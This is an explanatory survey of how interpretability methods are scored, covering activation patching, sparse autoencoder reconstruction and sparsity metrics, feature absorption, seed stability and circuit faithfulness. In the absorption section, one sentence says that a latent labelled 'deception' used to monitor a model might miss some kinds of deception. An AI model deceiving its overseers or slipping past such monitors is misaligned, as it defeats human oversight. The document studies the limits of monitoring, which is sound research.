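# Shared metrics and benchmarks for judging interpretability methods

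## Why interpretability methods are hard to score

Interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to explain what the internal parts of a neural network represent and how they combine to produce an output. It is needed because developers design the training process, but training sets the network's millions or billions of internal numbers without anyone deciding what each number should do. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), a review by 29 researchers, defines understanding a network as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve other practical goals with it. An interpretability method is a procedure that proposes an explanation of this kind. Researchers have produced many such methods, but have found it much harder to agree on how to tell a good one from a bad one.

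A language model receives text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", a competent model predicts "Mary". *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses this sentence to illustrate a task called indirect object identification. The task comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied it in GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Across 100,000 sentences of the same form, GPT-2 small ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The model can do the task, and interpretability methods try to explain how it does so.

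### Reading and changing activations

As the sentence passes through the network, each layer computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for every token. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads, which move information from one token's position to another's. By the final "to", the activations must contain something that leads the model to predict "Mary".

A probe is a simple classifier that learns to detect a concept from activations. To look for information about repeated names, a researcher could gather thousands of sentences, label each name according to whether it has already occurred, and train a probe to tell the two cases apart. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about repetition, but the model may not use it. Probes can succeed on activations that have no causal connection to the output, so Sharkey and colleagues recommend them only as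 a source of hypotheses. A probe can also detect only the concepts that the researcher thought to label.

Researchers test for causes by interfering with the network while it runs. Ablation removes a component's contribution. The crudest version sets the component's output to zero, but zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may depend on the output's usual average as a constant offset. Wang and colleagues found that zeroing gave noisy results. They instead replaced the output with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. This erases information that varies between sentences, such as which name a head passes on, but keeps what stays constant, such as the fact that the head passes on a name.

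Activation patching is more selective. It replaces an activation with the one that the same component produced on a different input. For example, the second input could make Mary the giver, as in "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave an apple to", so that the right continuation is "John". The researcher runs the model on this sentence and stores its activations, then runs it on the original sentence and overwrites one activation, such as the output of an attention head at the final token, with the stored one. If the prediction shifts from "Mary" towards "John", that head carried information that distinguishes the two sentences. Repeating the experiment for every head shows which heads affect the prediction.

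The map that activation patching produces depends on the experimenter's choices, as Heimersheim and Nanda explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024). If the altered sentence replaces Mary with Alice, patching locates the parts of the model that represent the names. If a third person does the giving instead, so that no name occurs twice, it locates the parts that respond to repetition. Copying activations from the altered sentence into the original shows which parts are necessary for the right answer, while copying the other way shows which are sufficient to restore it, and these can differ. Suppose that two heads must both carry correct information for the model to answer "Mary". Corrupting either head breaks the answer, so the first method finds both. Restoring only one head doesn't fix the answer, so the second method finds neither. If either head alone is enough,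 the results reverse.

Steering relies on the same access to activations but aims to change what the model writes, often by adding a vector that the researcher associates with a concept. For example, a researcher who thinks a direction represents formal language can add it during a run and see whether the text becomes more formal. Steering can therefore be used to test an explanation as well as to control the model.

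### Sparse autoencoders and circuits

All of these operations need units to operate on, and single neurons have proved a poor choice because many respond to several unrelated things. A popular explanation is the superposition hypothesis, that a network can represent more properties than its activations have dimensions, as long as only a few are present at a time.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to undo this packing. It is a small network that researchers train separately, on the activations of the model under study. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a benchmark for SAEs, write its basic form as follows:

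$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E\,x + b_E), \qquad \hat{x} = W_D\,h + b_D$$

Here $x$ is the activation. The encoder, on the left, turns it into $h$, a much longer list of numbers in which the ReLU function sets every negative entry to zero. Each entry of $h$ is a latent. The decoder, on the right, multiplies each latent's strength by its direction, a learned vector with as many entries as $x$, then adds up the results and the constant $b_D$ to obtain the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Training brings $\hat{x}$ closer to $x$ and penalises activity in $h$, so that each activation is reconstructed from a few latents in a large dictionary. The largest dictionaries that Karvonen and colleagues trained themselves had about 65,000 latents.

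For the final "to" in the example, an SAE might rewrite the activation as a sum of a few dozen directions. A researcher would then read texts on which each of these latents is active and label it, perhaps as "a personal name comes next" or "the passage is about shopping". The explanation consists of the active latents and their labels. It doesn't establish whether any latent matches a feature, meaning a property that the model itself represents, and Sharkey and colleagues concede that the field has no satisfactory formal definition of a feature.

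An SAE describes what an activation contains, but not the computation that produced the activation or uses it. To describe that computation, researchers treat the network as a graph whose nodes are components such as attention heads and whose edges are the flows of information between them. A circuit is the part of this graph that carries out a given task. For the Mary and John sentences, Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit of 26 attention heads. In outline, one group of heads detects that "John" has occurred twice, a second group keeps a third from attending to "John", and the third group copies the remaining name to the output.

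When researchers ablated the heads that copy the name, other heads that do not normally do this job took it over, so the ablation changed the mechanism under study. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which this backup made up for about 70% of the lost contribution, so the experimenter would see only about 30% of it.

### No answer key

Most machine-learning systems are easy to score in principle because somebody can supply the right answers. In the example, anyone can check that "Mary" is correct, but nobody can look up which heads GPT-2 small uses to get there or which features its activations contain. Chanin (2026) concludes in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* that we can't directly measure how well an SAE has learned a language model's true features as long as those features are unknown.

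Plausibility is a weak substitute. The three steps above are easy to believe because they are roughly what a person would do, but networks do not always work as people would. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small network that had learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, using Fourier transforms, a strategy that researchers understood only in retrospect. They also list explanations that looked convincing and later proved false or unstable. In one case, Bolukbasi and colleagues asked people to interpret directions in the activations of BERT, an older language model, and people gave the same direction very different meanings depending on which dataset the examples came from. Even arbitrarily chosen directions often have a plausible interpretation. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), still lists the relation between interpretation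 and truth as an open problem, alongside evaluation and benchmarking.

In place of an answer key, researchers use four substitutes.

A proxy metric is a measurable score that stands in for a quality nobody can measure directly, such as the accuracy with which an SAE reconstructs activations. Proxy metrics can rank hundreds of SAEs on any model with little compute, but a higher rank doesn't guarantee more insight. Karvonen and colleagues observe that an SAE with unlimited latents, only one of them active at a time, could in theory reconstruct everything perfectly without explaining anything.

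**Behaviour under intervention.** If a certain head copies the name, then ablating or patching it should change the model's prediction in a way the researcher can state beforehand. This test can show that a component has a causal effect on the prompts in the experiment, but it doesn't establish that the effect holds on other prompts. The backup heads also show that a network may compute its answer differently when a researcher intervenes on it.

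**Models with a known answer.** Mueller and colleagues trained a model to perform the indirect object task through a circuit they had fixed in advance, so they could score how well a method separates the circuit's edges from the rest. For SAEs, *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) generates artificial activations from a known dictionary (16,384 directions in the version Chanin later used), with correlations and hierarchies built in to make them more realistic. Researchers can then check directly whether a method recovers the known answer, but it is uncertain whether success carries over to a language model not built for the purpose. Some scores also cannot be computed on artificial activations, because their directions have no meaning to put into words.

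**Practical tasks with baselines.** The method has to beat a baseline, meaning a simple or standard technique, at a task such as removing dangerous knowledge from a model or detecting a concept in text. A win shows that the method is worth using. Neither a win nor a loss shows whether the underlying explanation is true, since the task may require very little understanding.

Researchers disagree about how much practical usefulness should count in judging a method. Sharkey and colleagues regard fair comparison with baselines, on real tasks that have not been cherry-picked, as the highest standard available, and they report that existing methods had not been consistently useful by that standard. Olah and colleagues (2020) had earlier worried in *Zoom In*, an essay that set out a programme for studying circuits, that the field asked too often whether a method was useful and too seldom whether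 it led to true statements.

### Why researchers wanted shared scores

Before common benchmarks existed, each group picked its own combination of these substitutes. Researchers compared new methods with older ones in what Mueller and colleagues call "ad hoc evaluations", using metrics that might not generalise. Existing tests of SAEs each covered one aspect of quality. According to Karvonen and colleagues, this led many developers to rely on reconstruction and sparsity, whose limitations were already known. Circuit researchers favoured tasks that were simple to define and study. Sharkey and colleagues call this "streetlight interpretability" and note that attempts to study arbitrary circuits had been less successful. As a result, two papers could each report an advance without readers being able to tell which method was better.

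Scoring errors can also accumulate, because researchers design SAEs by comparing small changes, such as a different sparsity penalty or activation function, and later work builds on whichever variant scored best. Chanin argues that the gains compound if the scores rank the variants correctly, but that otherwise researchers put effort into changes that only look better and miss real improvements.

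A benchmark fixes the models, the data and the scoring rule for everyone. This has worked well elsewhere in machine learning, but it also commits users to a view of what matters. Mueller and colleagues call a benchmark "a claim as to what should be considered important to a field". In the Mary and John circuit, for example, Wang and colleagues found heads that push the prediction away from "Mary". A researcher who wants to know what makes the model succeed has reason to leave these heads out, but one who wants to describe everything the model does on the task has to include them, so no single score will suit both.

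Researchers have continued to call for common standards since the benchmarks appeared. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) calls for guidelines that would have every laboratory state its claims in terms of nodes, edges, interventions and numerical outcomes, so that others could recompute the results. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) rates four families of methods on falsifiability, reproducibility and predictability, and finds that none meets all three. Probes clearly pass only on reproducibility, the criterion that SAEs fail.

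In 2020 Olah and colleagues described interpretability as pre-paradigmatic, Thomas Kuhn's term for a field without agreed objects, methods or standards of evaluation. Sharkey (2025) replies in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* that the field does have a paradigm, and that its current wave of work has entered a crisis. Researchers now have shared scores but contest many of them. These disputes may be a normal part of testing instruments in a maturing field, or they may show that researchers have yet to agree on what they are trying to measure.

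## Reconstruction and sparsity in sparse autoencoders

Reconstruction and sparsity became the default scores for sparse autoencoders partly because both come from the training objective, so anyone who trains one already has both scores without needing labelled data.

### The training loss and its two scores

In its basic form, an SAE minimises this loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert h \rVert_1$$

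The first term is the squared distance between the activation $x$ and its reconstruction $\hat{x}$. The second is the sum of the strengths of all the latents in $h$, multiplied by the coefficient $\lambda$. If $\lambda$ were zero, the SAE could use its whole dictionary on every token. Raising $\lambda$ makes it use fewer latents.

Researchers want to limit L0, the number of latents active on a token, averaged over many tokens. The number of active latents changes only in whole steps, which gives gradient descent no useful gradient, so the loss penalises the sum of the latents' strengths instead. This penalty makes the SAE underestimate those strengths. For example, if a latent should have a strength of 1, training finds the strength $a$ that minimises $(1-a)^2 + \lambda a$, where $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty, and the minimum is at $a = 1 - \lambda/2$. In *Scaling and evaluating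 sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem with a design called TopK, which keeps the $k$ strongest latents on each token and sets the rest to zero. TopK trains on reconstruction error alone, and the researcher sets L0 directly by choosing $k$.

Reconstruction error is hard to interpret by itself, because an error of a given size may fall on a part of the activation that the model ignores or on one that it depends on. Researchers therefore also run the model with $\hat{x}$ in place of $x$ and measure how much its predictions suffer. The usual score is loss recovered, which Karvonen and colleagues write as

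$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

Each $H$ is the model's average cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the loss of the untouched model, $H^*$ is the loss with the SAE's reconstruction replacing the activation, and $H_0$ is the loss with the activation set to zero (zero-ablation). A score of 1 means that the reconstruction does not increase the loss, and a score of 0 means that it increases the loss as much as zero-ablation does.

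A hypothetical model has a loss of 2.5, which rises to 12.0 under zero-ablation and to 2.9 with the reconstruction. Loss recovered is $(2.9 - 12.0)/(2.5 - 12.0) = 9.1/9.5$, or about 96%. Despite this high score, the loss has risen by 0.4, so the geometric mean probability of the right token has fallen by about a third. A much worse SAE that pushed the loss up to 4.0 would still score 84%. Both scores are high because they are measured against zero-ablation, which severely damages the model. A loss of 12.0 is worse than uniform guessing over GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, which would give 10.8.

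The same thing happens with real models. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4 and report that it recovered 98.2% of the loss by this measure. They preferred to measure how much training compute a language model would need to reach the loss that GPT-4 has with the reconstruction in place. This was 10% of the compute OpenAI used to pretrain GPT-4.

### How the curve became the main yardstick

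Reconstruction and sparsity have to be judged together because an SAE can reconstruct better by activating more latents. Researchers therefore train each design at several levels of sparsity and plot reconstruction quality, or loss recovered, against L0. The resulting trade-off curve is also called the sparsity-fidelity curve or frontier. One design beats another if it reconstructs better at the same L0 across the range.

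Researchers have justified most new SAE designs by comparing their trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity with that of earlier designs. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, TopK had a better curve than the basic ReLU SAE, by a margin that grew with dictionary size. It roughly matched the Gated SAE, which separates the decision whether a latent is active from the estimate of its strength. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, applied TopK's limit on active latents to a whole batch of tokens, which lets complicated tokens use more latents than simple ones. BatchTopK reconstructed activations better than TopK at the same average sparsity on GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B. Its results were comparable to those of JumpReLU SAEs, which set a latent to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold. In late 2024, *Llama Scope*, a project that trained SAEs on Llama-3.1-8B,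 called the trade-off a canonical metric.

The curve takes little compute to measure, and it separates similar SAEs well. In his audit of SAE scores, Chanin found none that separated them as clearly as reconstruction error. Work on the curve also exposed faults in SAEs, such as latents that stop activating during training and never recover. This happens to many latents in large dictionaries, and to up to 90% of them in some of Gao and colleagues' runs. These dead latents raise reconstruction error and waste compute. Two changes to training reduced their share to 7% in the largest SAE.

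The curve of reconstruction error against sparsity doesn't show which point on it a researcher should choose. When Gao and colleagues allowed more latents to be active, simple descriptions of the latents in terms of token patterns became less accurate, while single latents became better at detecting known concepts, up to a point. Dictionaries of different sizes are also hard to compare, because a wider dictionary has more latents to choose from and can reach a low error more easily. For this reason Gao and colleagues, whose paper made TopK popular, said that improving the curve was not the goal and proposed several other measures.

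### A perfect score without an explanation

Karvonen and colleagues imagine an unlimited SAE with an L0 of 1. It would get a perfect score by reserving one latent for every activation the model produces. On the final "to" of the Mary and John sentence, a single latent would be active, and its only accurate label would be "this sentence, at this word". If Alice replaced Mary, a different latent would be active, and the dictionary would not show that the two sentences have the same structure.

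An SAE of ordinary size can reconstruct activations well even if its dictionary is bad. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026) generated artificial activations from known directions and trained four leading SAE designs on them. Three of the four explained about 71% of the variance in the activations but recovered only 7–9% of the true directions. Their dictionaries contained vectors that could be combined to approximate the activations, without including most of the true directions.

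### Feature absorption

In that experiment, low error did not guarantee the right dictionary. Feature absorption is more troubling, because the loss is lower for a wrong one. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, traced it to hierarchies, in which one property implies another. For example, every pig is a mammal, so whenever a model represents "pig" it may well represent "mammal" too.

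Let the orthogonal unit vectors $m$ and $p$ be the model's directions for "mammal" and "pig". Ignoring whatever else the model represents, text about a pig produces the activation $m + p$, and text about any other mammal produces $m$. A researcher would want a dictionary with one latent for each property. On text about a pig, both latents are active and their directions add up to $m + p$.

There is a cheaper dictionary. Its second latent has the direction $m + p$, so on a pig this latent reconstructs the whole activation alone and the first can stay at zero. Suppose that a text has 30 tokens about other mammals and 10 about pigs:

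| | One latent per property | After absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Active on another mammal | "mammal" | "mammal" |
| Active on a pig | "mammal" and "pig" | "pig" only |
| Total activations over the 40 tokens | 30 + 20 = 50 | 30 + 10 = 40 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |

The second dictionary reconstructs equally well with a lower L0, so it is at a better point on the curve. But its first latent represents "mammal, except pigs". Someone who read the texts that activate it most would see dogs, whales and horses, label it "mammal", and have no reason to suspect that it excludes pigs.

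Training can reach this dictionary by small steps. Let $\delta$ measure the degree of absorption, from 0 for none to 1 for complete. Give the "pig" latent the direction $p + \delta m$, and let the encoder set the "mammal" latent's strength by projecting the activation onto $m - \delta p$. On a pig, the "mammal" latent then has strength $1 - \delta$ and the "pig" latent has strength 1, so the reconstruction is

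$$(1-\delta)\,m + (p + \delta m) = m + p$$

This is exact for every $\delta$, but the sparsity penalty is $q_{\text{pig}}(2 - \delta) + q_{\text{other}}$, where $q_{\text{pig}}$ and $q_{\text{other}}$ are the shares of tokens about pigs and about other mammals. The penalty falls steadily as $\delta$ grows, so each small step towards absorption lowers the loss, however small $\lambda$ is. Many SAEs fix the length of every direction at 1, which weakens the incentive but doesn't remove it, because the penalty for a pig token then falls from 2 to about 1.41 instead of to 1. TopK SAEs have no such penalty, but they can use a latent freed by absorption to reconstruct something else.

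This derivation covers only one family of dictionaries, so Chanin and colleagues also trained SAEs on artificial data with four properties, each represented by a known direction. When the properties occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four directions. When the researchers made one property occur only with another, without changing the first property's overall frequency, absorption appeared in that pair, while the other two latents remained correct. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports the same pattern in a larger artificial hierarchy and presents a design that avoids it there.

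In Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues looked for latents that track the first letter of a word, a property with a clear right answer. One latent seemed to represent "starts with S". It classified words well, with an F1 score of 0.81 (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and 1 is perfect), but it was inactive on the word "short", where a latent specific to that word was active instead. The "short" latent's direction had only about a fifth of the main latent's alignment with a probe's "starts with S" direction, but it was active about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount. Ablating it had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. The effect disappeared when the researchers first removed the "starts with S" component from the latent.

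"A is for Absorption" reports that SAE latents often fail to fire on some examples of their concept because a more specific latent fires instead. It found this problem, called absorption, in every one of the several hundred language-model SAEs it tested, and more of it in wider and sparser SAEs. The count is probably too low, because it includes only cases in which a single latent takes over completely. Changing the SAE's size or sparsity reduced absorption but did not eliminate it. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to monitor a model for deception with a latent labelled "deception", since the latent might work on every example the researcher checked and still miss some kinds of deception.

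A strong sparsity penalty can also distort a hierarchy in the opposite direction, by merging the specific properties into the general one. *HiPACE* (Zhang, 2026) analyzes a simple model where $k$ related properties, such as several kinds of fruit, are active at once, and each adds a detail of size $\alpha$ to what they share. In this model, one shared latent gives a lower training loss than $k$ separate ones whenever $\lambda$ exceeds $\alpha^2 k/(k-1)$. Merging does increase reconstruction error here, because the SAE loses the details, so the result depends on $\lambda$. Zhang then measured how the latents for families of related words lie relative to each other in SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, a small open model, and found the ordering that the formula predicts, including in families held back for a final test.

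### Different seeds, different dictionaries

If an SAE's latents were the model's own features, a second training run should produce the same latents. Paulo and Belrose tested this on Pythia-160M in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025). They trained two SAEs with about 33,000 latents each on the sixth feedforward block, the part of a layer that processes each token separately. Both SAEs were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in the random seed that set their starting weights.

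The order of the latents in a dictionary is arbitrary, so Paulo and Belrose first paired each latent in one SAE with a latent in the other. They used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity, once for the encoder vectors and once for the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 in each, where 1 means the directions are identical and 0 means they are at right angles. By this definition, the two SAEs shared 42% of their latents. After seven more runs, about 35% of an SAE's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Two SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B with different seeds, each with 131,000 latents, shared only 30%.

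The latents without a counterpart had lower interpretability scores on average, but many had clear descriptions, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Any single run therefore misses some latents that a researcher would have found meaningful. Absorption does not seem to be the main cause of the missing counterparts, since letting more latents be active should reduce absorption, but it also reduced the overlap between seeds.

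Two such dictionaries can have the same L0 and the same error, so the trade-off curve can't be used to choose between them. Relying on the curve may even have led designers to choose less stable dictionaries. TopK SAEs had a better trade-off curve than ReLU SAEs, but the features they learned depended more on the seed, even at equal sparsity. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of activations rather than a list of the features the model actually uses.

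### Scoring consistency across runs

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, accept that instability is a serious problem but deny that it is inevitable. They argue that researchers should report consistency across runs as a standard score, and propose the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC). For two dictionaries $A$ and $A'$ with $n$ latents each, it is

$$\text{PW-MCC}(A, A') = \frac{1}{n} \max_{M} \sum_{(i,j) \in M} \frac{|\langle a_i, a'_j \rangle|}{\lVert a_i \rVert \, \lVert a'_j \rVert}$$

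Here $M$ is a one-to-one pairing of the latents, $a_i$ and $a'_j$ are the directions of two paired latents, and the fraction is their absolute cosine similarity. The score is the average similarity under the best pairing, and it equals 1 when the dictionaries differ only in the order and scale of their latents.

In Song and colleagues' comparison, TopK SAEs with about 16,000 latents had an average similarity of roughly 0.80 on Pythia-160M. This contradicts Paulo and Belrose's 42% less directly than it seems to, because the 42% is a share above a threshold. Song and colleagues also used dictionaries half as large, trained them on another part of the network, and chose the training settings that gave each design its highest consistency. They found TopK and BatchTopK to be the most stable designs, the reverse of Paulo and Belrose's finding, so which designs are stable probably depends on how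 researchers train them.

Latents that were active more often tended to be more consistent across runs. The rarest latents had an average similarity of 0.51 with their partners in another run, and the most frequent had 0.96. Pairs with more similar directions also tended to have more similar meanings. A language model rated how closely the descriptions of paired latents agreed, on a scale from 1 to 10. The most similar pairs averaged 8.3, and the least similar averaged 1.7.

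Song and colleagues used artificial data with known directions to test whether agreement between runs, measured by PW-MCC, indicates a correct dictionary. When the SAE had exactly as many latents as there were true directions, PW-MCC rose and fell with similarity to the true dictionary. But PW-MCC can be low for a good dictionary when the SAE has extra latents. With 160 latents for 80 true directions, it was only 0.77, although similarity to the true dictionary was 0.95, because different runs could end up with different good matches for the same direction.

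A bad dictionary can also score high on consistency. A method that ignored the model and always returned the same list of directions would score a perfect 1. Absorption is a more realistic worry, since the loss favours it whatever the seed, so two SAEs that both leave pigs out of "mammal" would agree with each other. Comparing runs can reveal flaws specific to one run, but not errors that the training objective causes every time.

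*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) suggests that one-to-one pairing may also exaggerate the disagreement between runs. The paper estimated how likely each latent was to have a similar counterpart in another run. The unstable latents did not reappear individually, but together they occupied the same low-dimensional regions of activation space in each run. One-to-one pairing would count this as disagreement, just as it would for two differently rotated pairs of axes that describe the same plane. If this holds widely, different seeds produce latents that cover the same regions but divide them differently. That is reassuring about the SAE as a whole, but less so for a researcher who wants to label a single latent. The unstable latents also had little individual effect on the model, so losing one may matter less than one would think from the raw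 percentages.

### What remains of the yardstick

Karvonen and colleagues regard good performance on the reconstruction-sparsity curve as "necessary but not sufficient". Optimising reconstruction at a given sparsity did produce interpretable latents, and an SAE that reconstructs badly may leave out what the model relies on. These are good reasons to set a minimum standard of fidelity, but weaker reasons to rank SAEs by small differences above it. Karvonen and colleagues warn that small gains need not mean better representations. Matryoshka SAEs, for example, do slightly worse on the curve but better on several of their other tests.

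Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, turn the idea of a minimum into a formal test. They replace a model's activation at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction and use the result to derive an upper limit on the original model's loss on new text. In simplified form,

$$R(M) \le R(h) + \epsilon + \Delta\eta$$

where $R(M)$ is the original model's expected loss and $R(h)$ is its loss when it runs on reconstructions made only from latents that were active in an earlier calibration sample. The term $\epsilon$ is the average change in loss that the reconstruction causes, $\eta$ is how often new text needs a latent from outside that sample, and $\Delta$ is the largest possible difference in loss. The final version adds a margin for sampling error. An SAE passes if the limit is lower than the loss of uniform guessing over the vocabulary.

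The test sets a low standard and concerns only predictions. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal state that it does not address whether individual latents are interpretable. The dictionary that leaves pigs out of "mammal" would pass as easily as the correct one, because both reconstruct the activation perfectly.

Even so, some widely used kinds of SAE failed. The SAEs for GPT-2 small, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B each passed at the layer chosen for the main comparison, but in Llama-3-8B the result depended heavily on the layer. At layer 30 the reconstruction changed the loss by 0.9 bits, and the model's top prediction stayed the same 67% of the time. At layer 4 the loss changed by 10.4 bits, and the top prediction stayed the same less than 1% of the time. Layers 4, 8, 12 and 16 would have failed with any amount of test data. Part of the error may come from keeping only the 64 strongest latents on each token,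 whether or not the SAE's designers had intended such a limit. The reconstructions at early layers were also less accurate, and later layers amplified their errors. GPT-2 small varied much less between layers, so researchers need to run the test separately for each model, SAE and layer.

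## Faithfulness, completeness and minimality of circuits

A researcher who proposes a circuit claims that certain components carry out a task and that the rest of the network contributes little. Ablating everything outside the circuit can test this claim, because the model should still do the task. Wang and colleagues based three criteria on this idea when they studied the Mary and John sentences, and most later circuit scores build on those criteria.

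### Three criteria for one circuit

A language model gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit, and then converts these scores into probabilities. Wang and colleagues measured performance by the logit difference, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. GPT-2 small averaged 3.56 on the task, a difference that makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

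Let $m(C)$ be the average logit difference when only the circuit $C$ runs normally. Wang and colleagues computed it by ablating every other attention head with their averaging method. If $N$ is the full network, then $m(N)$ is 3.56. Faithfulness requires the circuit to perform like the full network, so this gap should be small:

$$|m(N) - m(C)|$$

The gap for the 26-head circuit was 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's logit difference. This figure covers only attention heads, because Wang and colleagues left the feedforward blocks running throughout. However, the model could not do the task when they removed all the feedforward blocks after the first layer.

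Faithfulness doesn't show whether a circuit includes everything the model uses. Suppose that a network contains two identical, separate circuits and gives the right answer if either of them works. Each is perfectly faithful by itself but describes only half of the mechanism. Completeness therefore requires the circuit and the network to stay alike when the researcher removes the same heads from both. For every subset $K$ of the circuit, this gap should be small:

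$$|m(C \setminus K) - m(N \setminus K)|$$

In the example, let $C$ be one of the two copies and let $K = C$. Removing $K$ leaves the circuit empty, so it fails, while the network still succeeds using the other copy. The large gap between them shows that $C$ omits the other copy.

A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues could test only a sample. Random subsets gave small gaps, and so did whole groups of heads with the same role. They then built subsets one head at a time, choosing each head to widen the gap as much as possible. This search found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference, so after some removals the circuit no longer behaved like the model. Most of these subsets mixed heads from several groups and had no obvious interpretation.

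Minimality requires that no part of the circuit be idle. For every head $v$, there should be some subset $K$ of the other heads for which this quantity is large:

$$|m(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - m(C \setminus K)|$$

The researcher removes $K$ first because a spare copy of a head can hide that head's contribution. If the circuit includes both copies, it fails only when both are removed. Every head in the Mary and John circuit passed this test, but the standard was low, since the smallest passing effects were about 1% of the original logit difference.

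Wang and colleagues also scored a cruder circuit, which left out the backup heads and the heads that push the prediction away from "Mary". Its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, so it was the better explanation by that criterion. It was less complete when tested with random subsets and whole groups of heads, but the head-by-head search, the most demanding test, found similarly large gaps in both circuits.

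### Faithfulness as a ratio

A gap of 0.46 means something different on a task where the model's logit difference is 1 than on one where it is 10. Later studies usually report a ratio instead:

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m(\varnothing)$ is the performance of the empty circuit, with everything ablated. The full network scores 1 and the empty circuit scores 0. If $m(N)$ is 3.0 and $m(\varnothing)$ is 0.5, a circuit with $m(C) = 2.5$ scores $2.0/2.5 = 0.8$. A circuit with $m(C) = 3.5$ scores $3.0/2.5 = 1.2$, so it does the task better than the full network.

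This can happen because some components suppress the right answer. Omitting the heads that suppress "Mary" from a circuit raises its logit difference. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) likewise attributes ratios above 1 in a small model to the neurons outside the circuit, which on balance suppress the answer. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a ratio of 3.48 for a circuit in Pythia-70m, but only 0.07 for a circuit in the larger model Gemma. Ratios can also be negative, which in *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding and testing circuits, means that an intervention has pushed performance below that of the corrupted run used as the zero point.

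A higher ratio is therefore better only up to 1. Circuits that score 0.8 and 1.2 are equally far from the model's behaviour, but their average is 1, which wrongly suggests a perfect match. The ratio also describes a circuit of only one size, so Mueller and colleagues integrate scores over many sizes in MIB.

Completeness can also be scored as a ratio. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) ablates the circuit, leaves the rest of the network running and substitutes the result for $m(C)$ in the formula above. A score of 0 is best, because it means nothing outside the circuit can do the task. This is Wang and colleagues' test applied to a single subset, with $K$ equal to the whole circuit. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) also removes the whole circuit, on the grounds that a small sample of subsets may give unreliable results.

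The simpler test does find some omissions. *Sparse Transformer* reports a 20-neuron circuit for each of 16 prompts. Fourteen of the circuits reproduced at least 95% of the model's probability for the right word. But removing the circuit cut that probability to a fifth or less for only 11 of the 16 prompts, so some prompts had other pathways that could produce the same word. However, the test would miss a backup head outside the circuit if that head depended on information from heads inside it. Removing the whole circuit would also disable the backup, so the circuit would look complete.

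### How the ablation changes the score

All of these formulas depend on how the researcher removes a component. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) listed six choices this involves, such as what value replaces an activation and whether to ablate a component at every token or only some. They compared seven earlier circuit studies and found that no two had made the same choices.

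They then rescored the Mary and John circuit. Wang and colleagues had described it as a set of edges but tested it by ablating nodes. Ablating a node changes what every later component receives from it, while ablating an edge changes what only one component receives. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead, the scores rose substantially. The median score was well over 100% when they ablated edges at the token positions the circuit specifies, which most closely matches the original hypothesis. The score fell when they ablated heads at every token position. It also fell when they used activation patching, which they call resample ablation, instead of averages, though for edges the drop was not statistically significant.

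The order of averaging and dividing also affected the score. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences first, then divided the circuit's average by the model's. An alternative is to compute a percentage for each sentence and average the percentages. Suppose the model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Dividing the averages gives $2/2.25$, or 89%. Averaging the percentages, 75% and 200%, gives 138%. The second method also gave much higher scores on the real data.

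The 87% was also an average over very uneven results. The circuit did systematically better on sentences that name the giver first ("When John and Mary…") than on those that name the recipient first. A few sentences had scores in the tens of thousands of percent. Miller and colleagues argue that a good circuit should match the model on most inputs, because very high and very low scores can cancel out and make the average look right.

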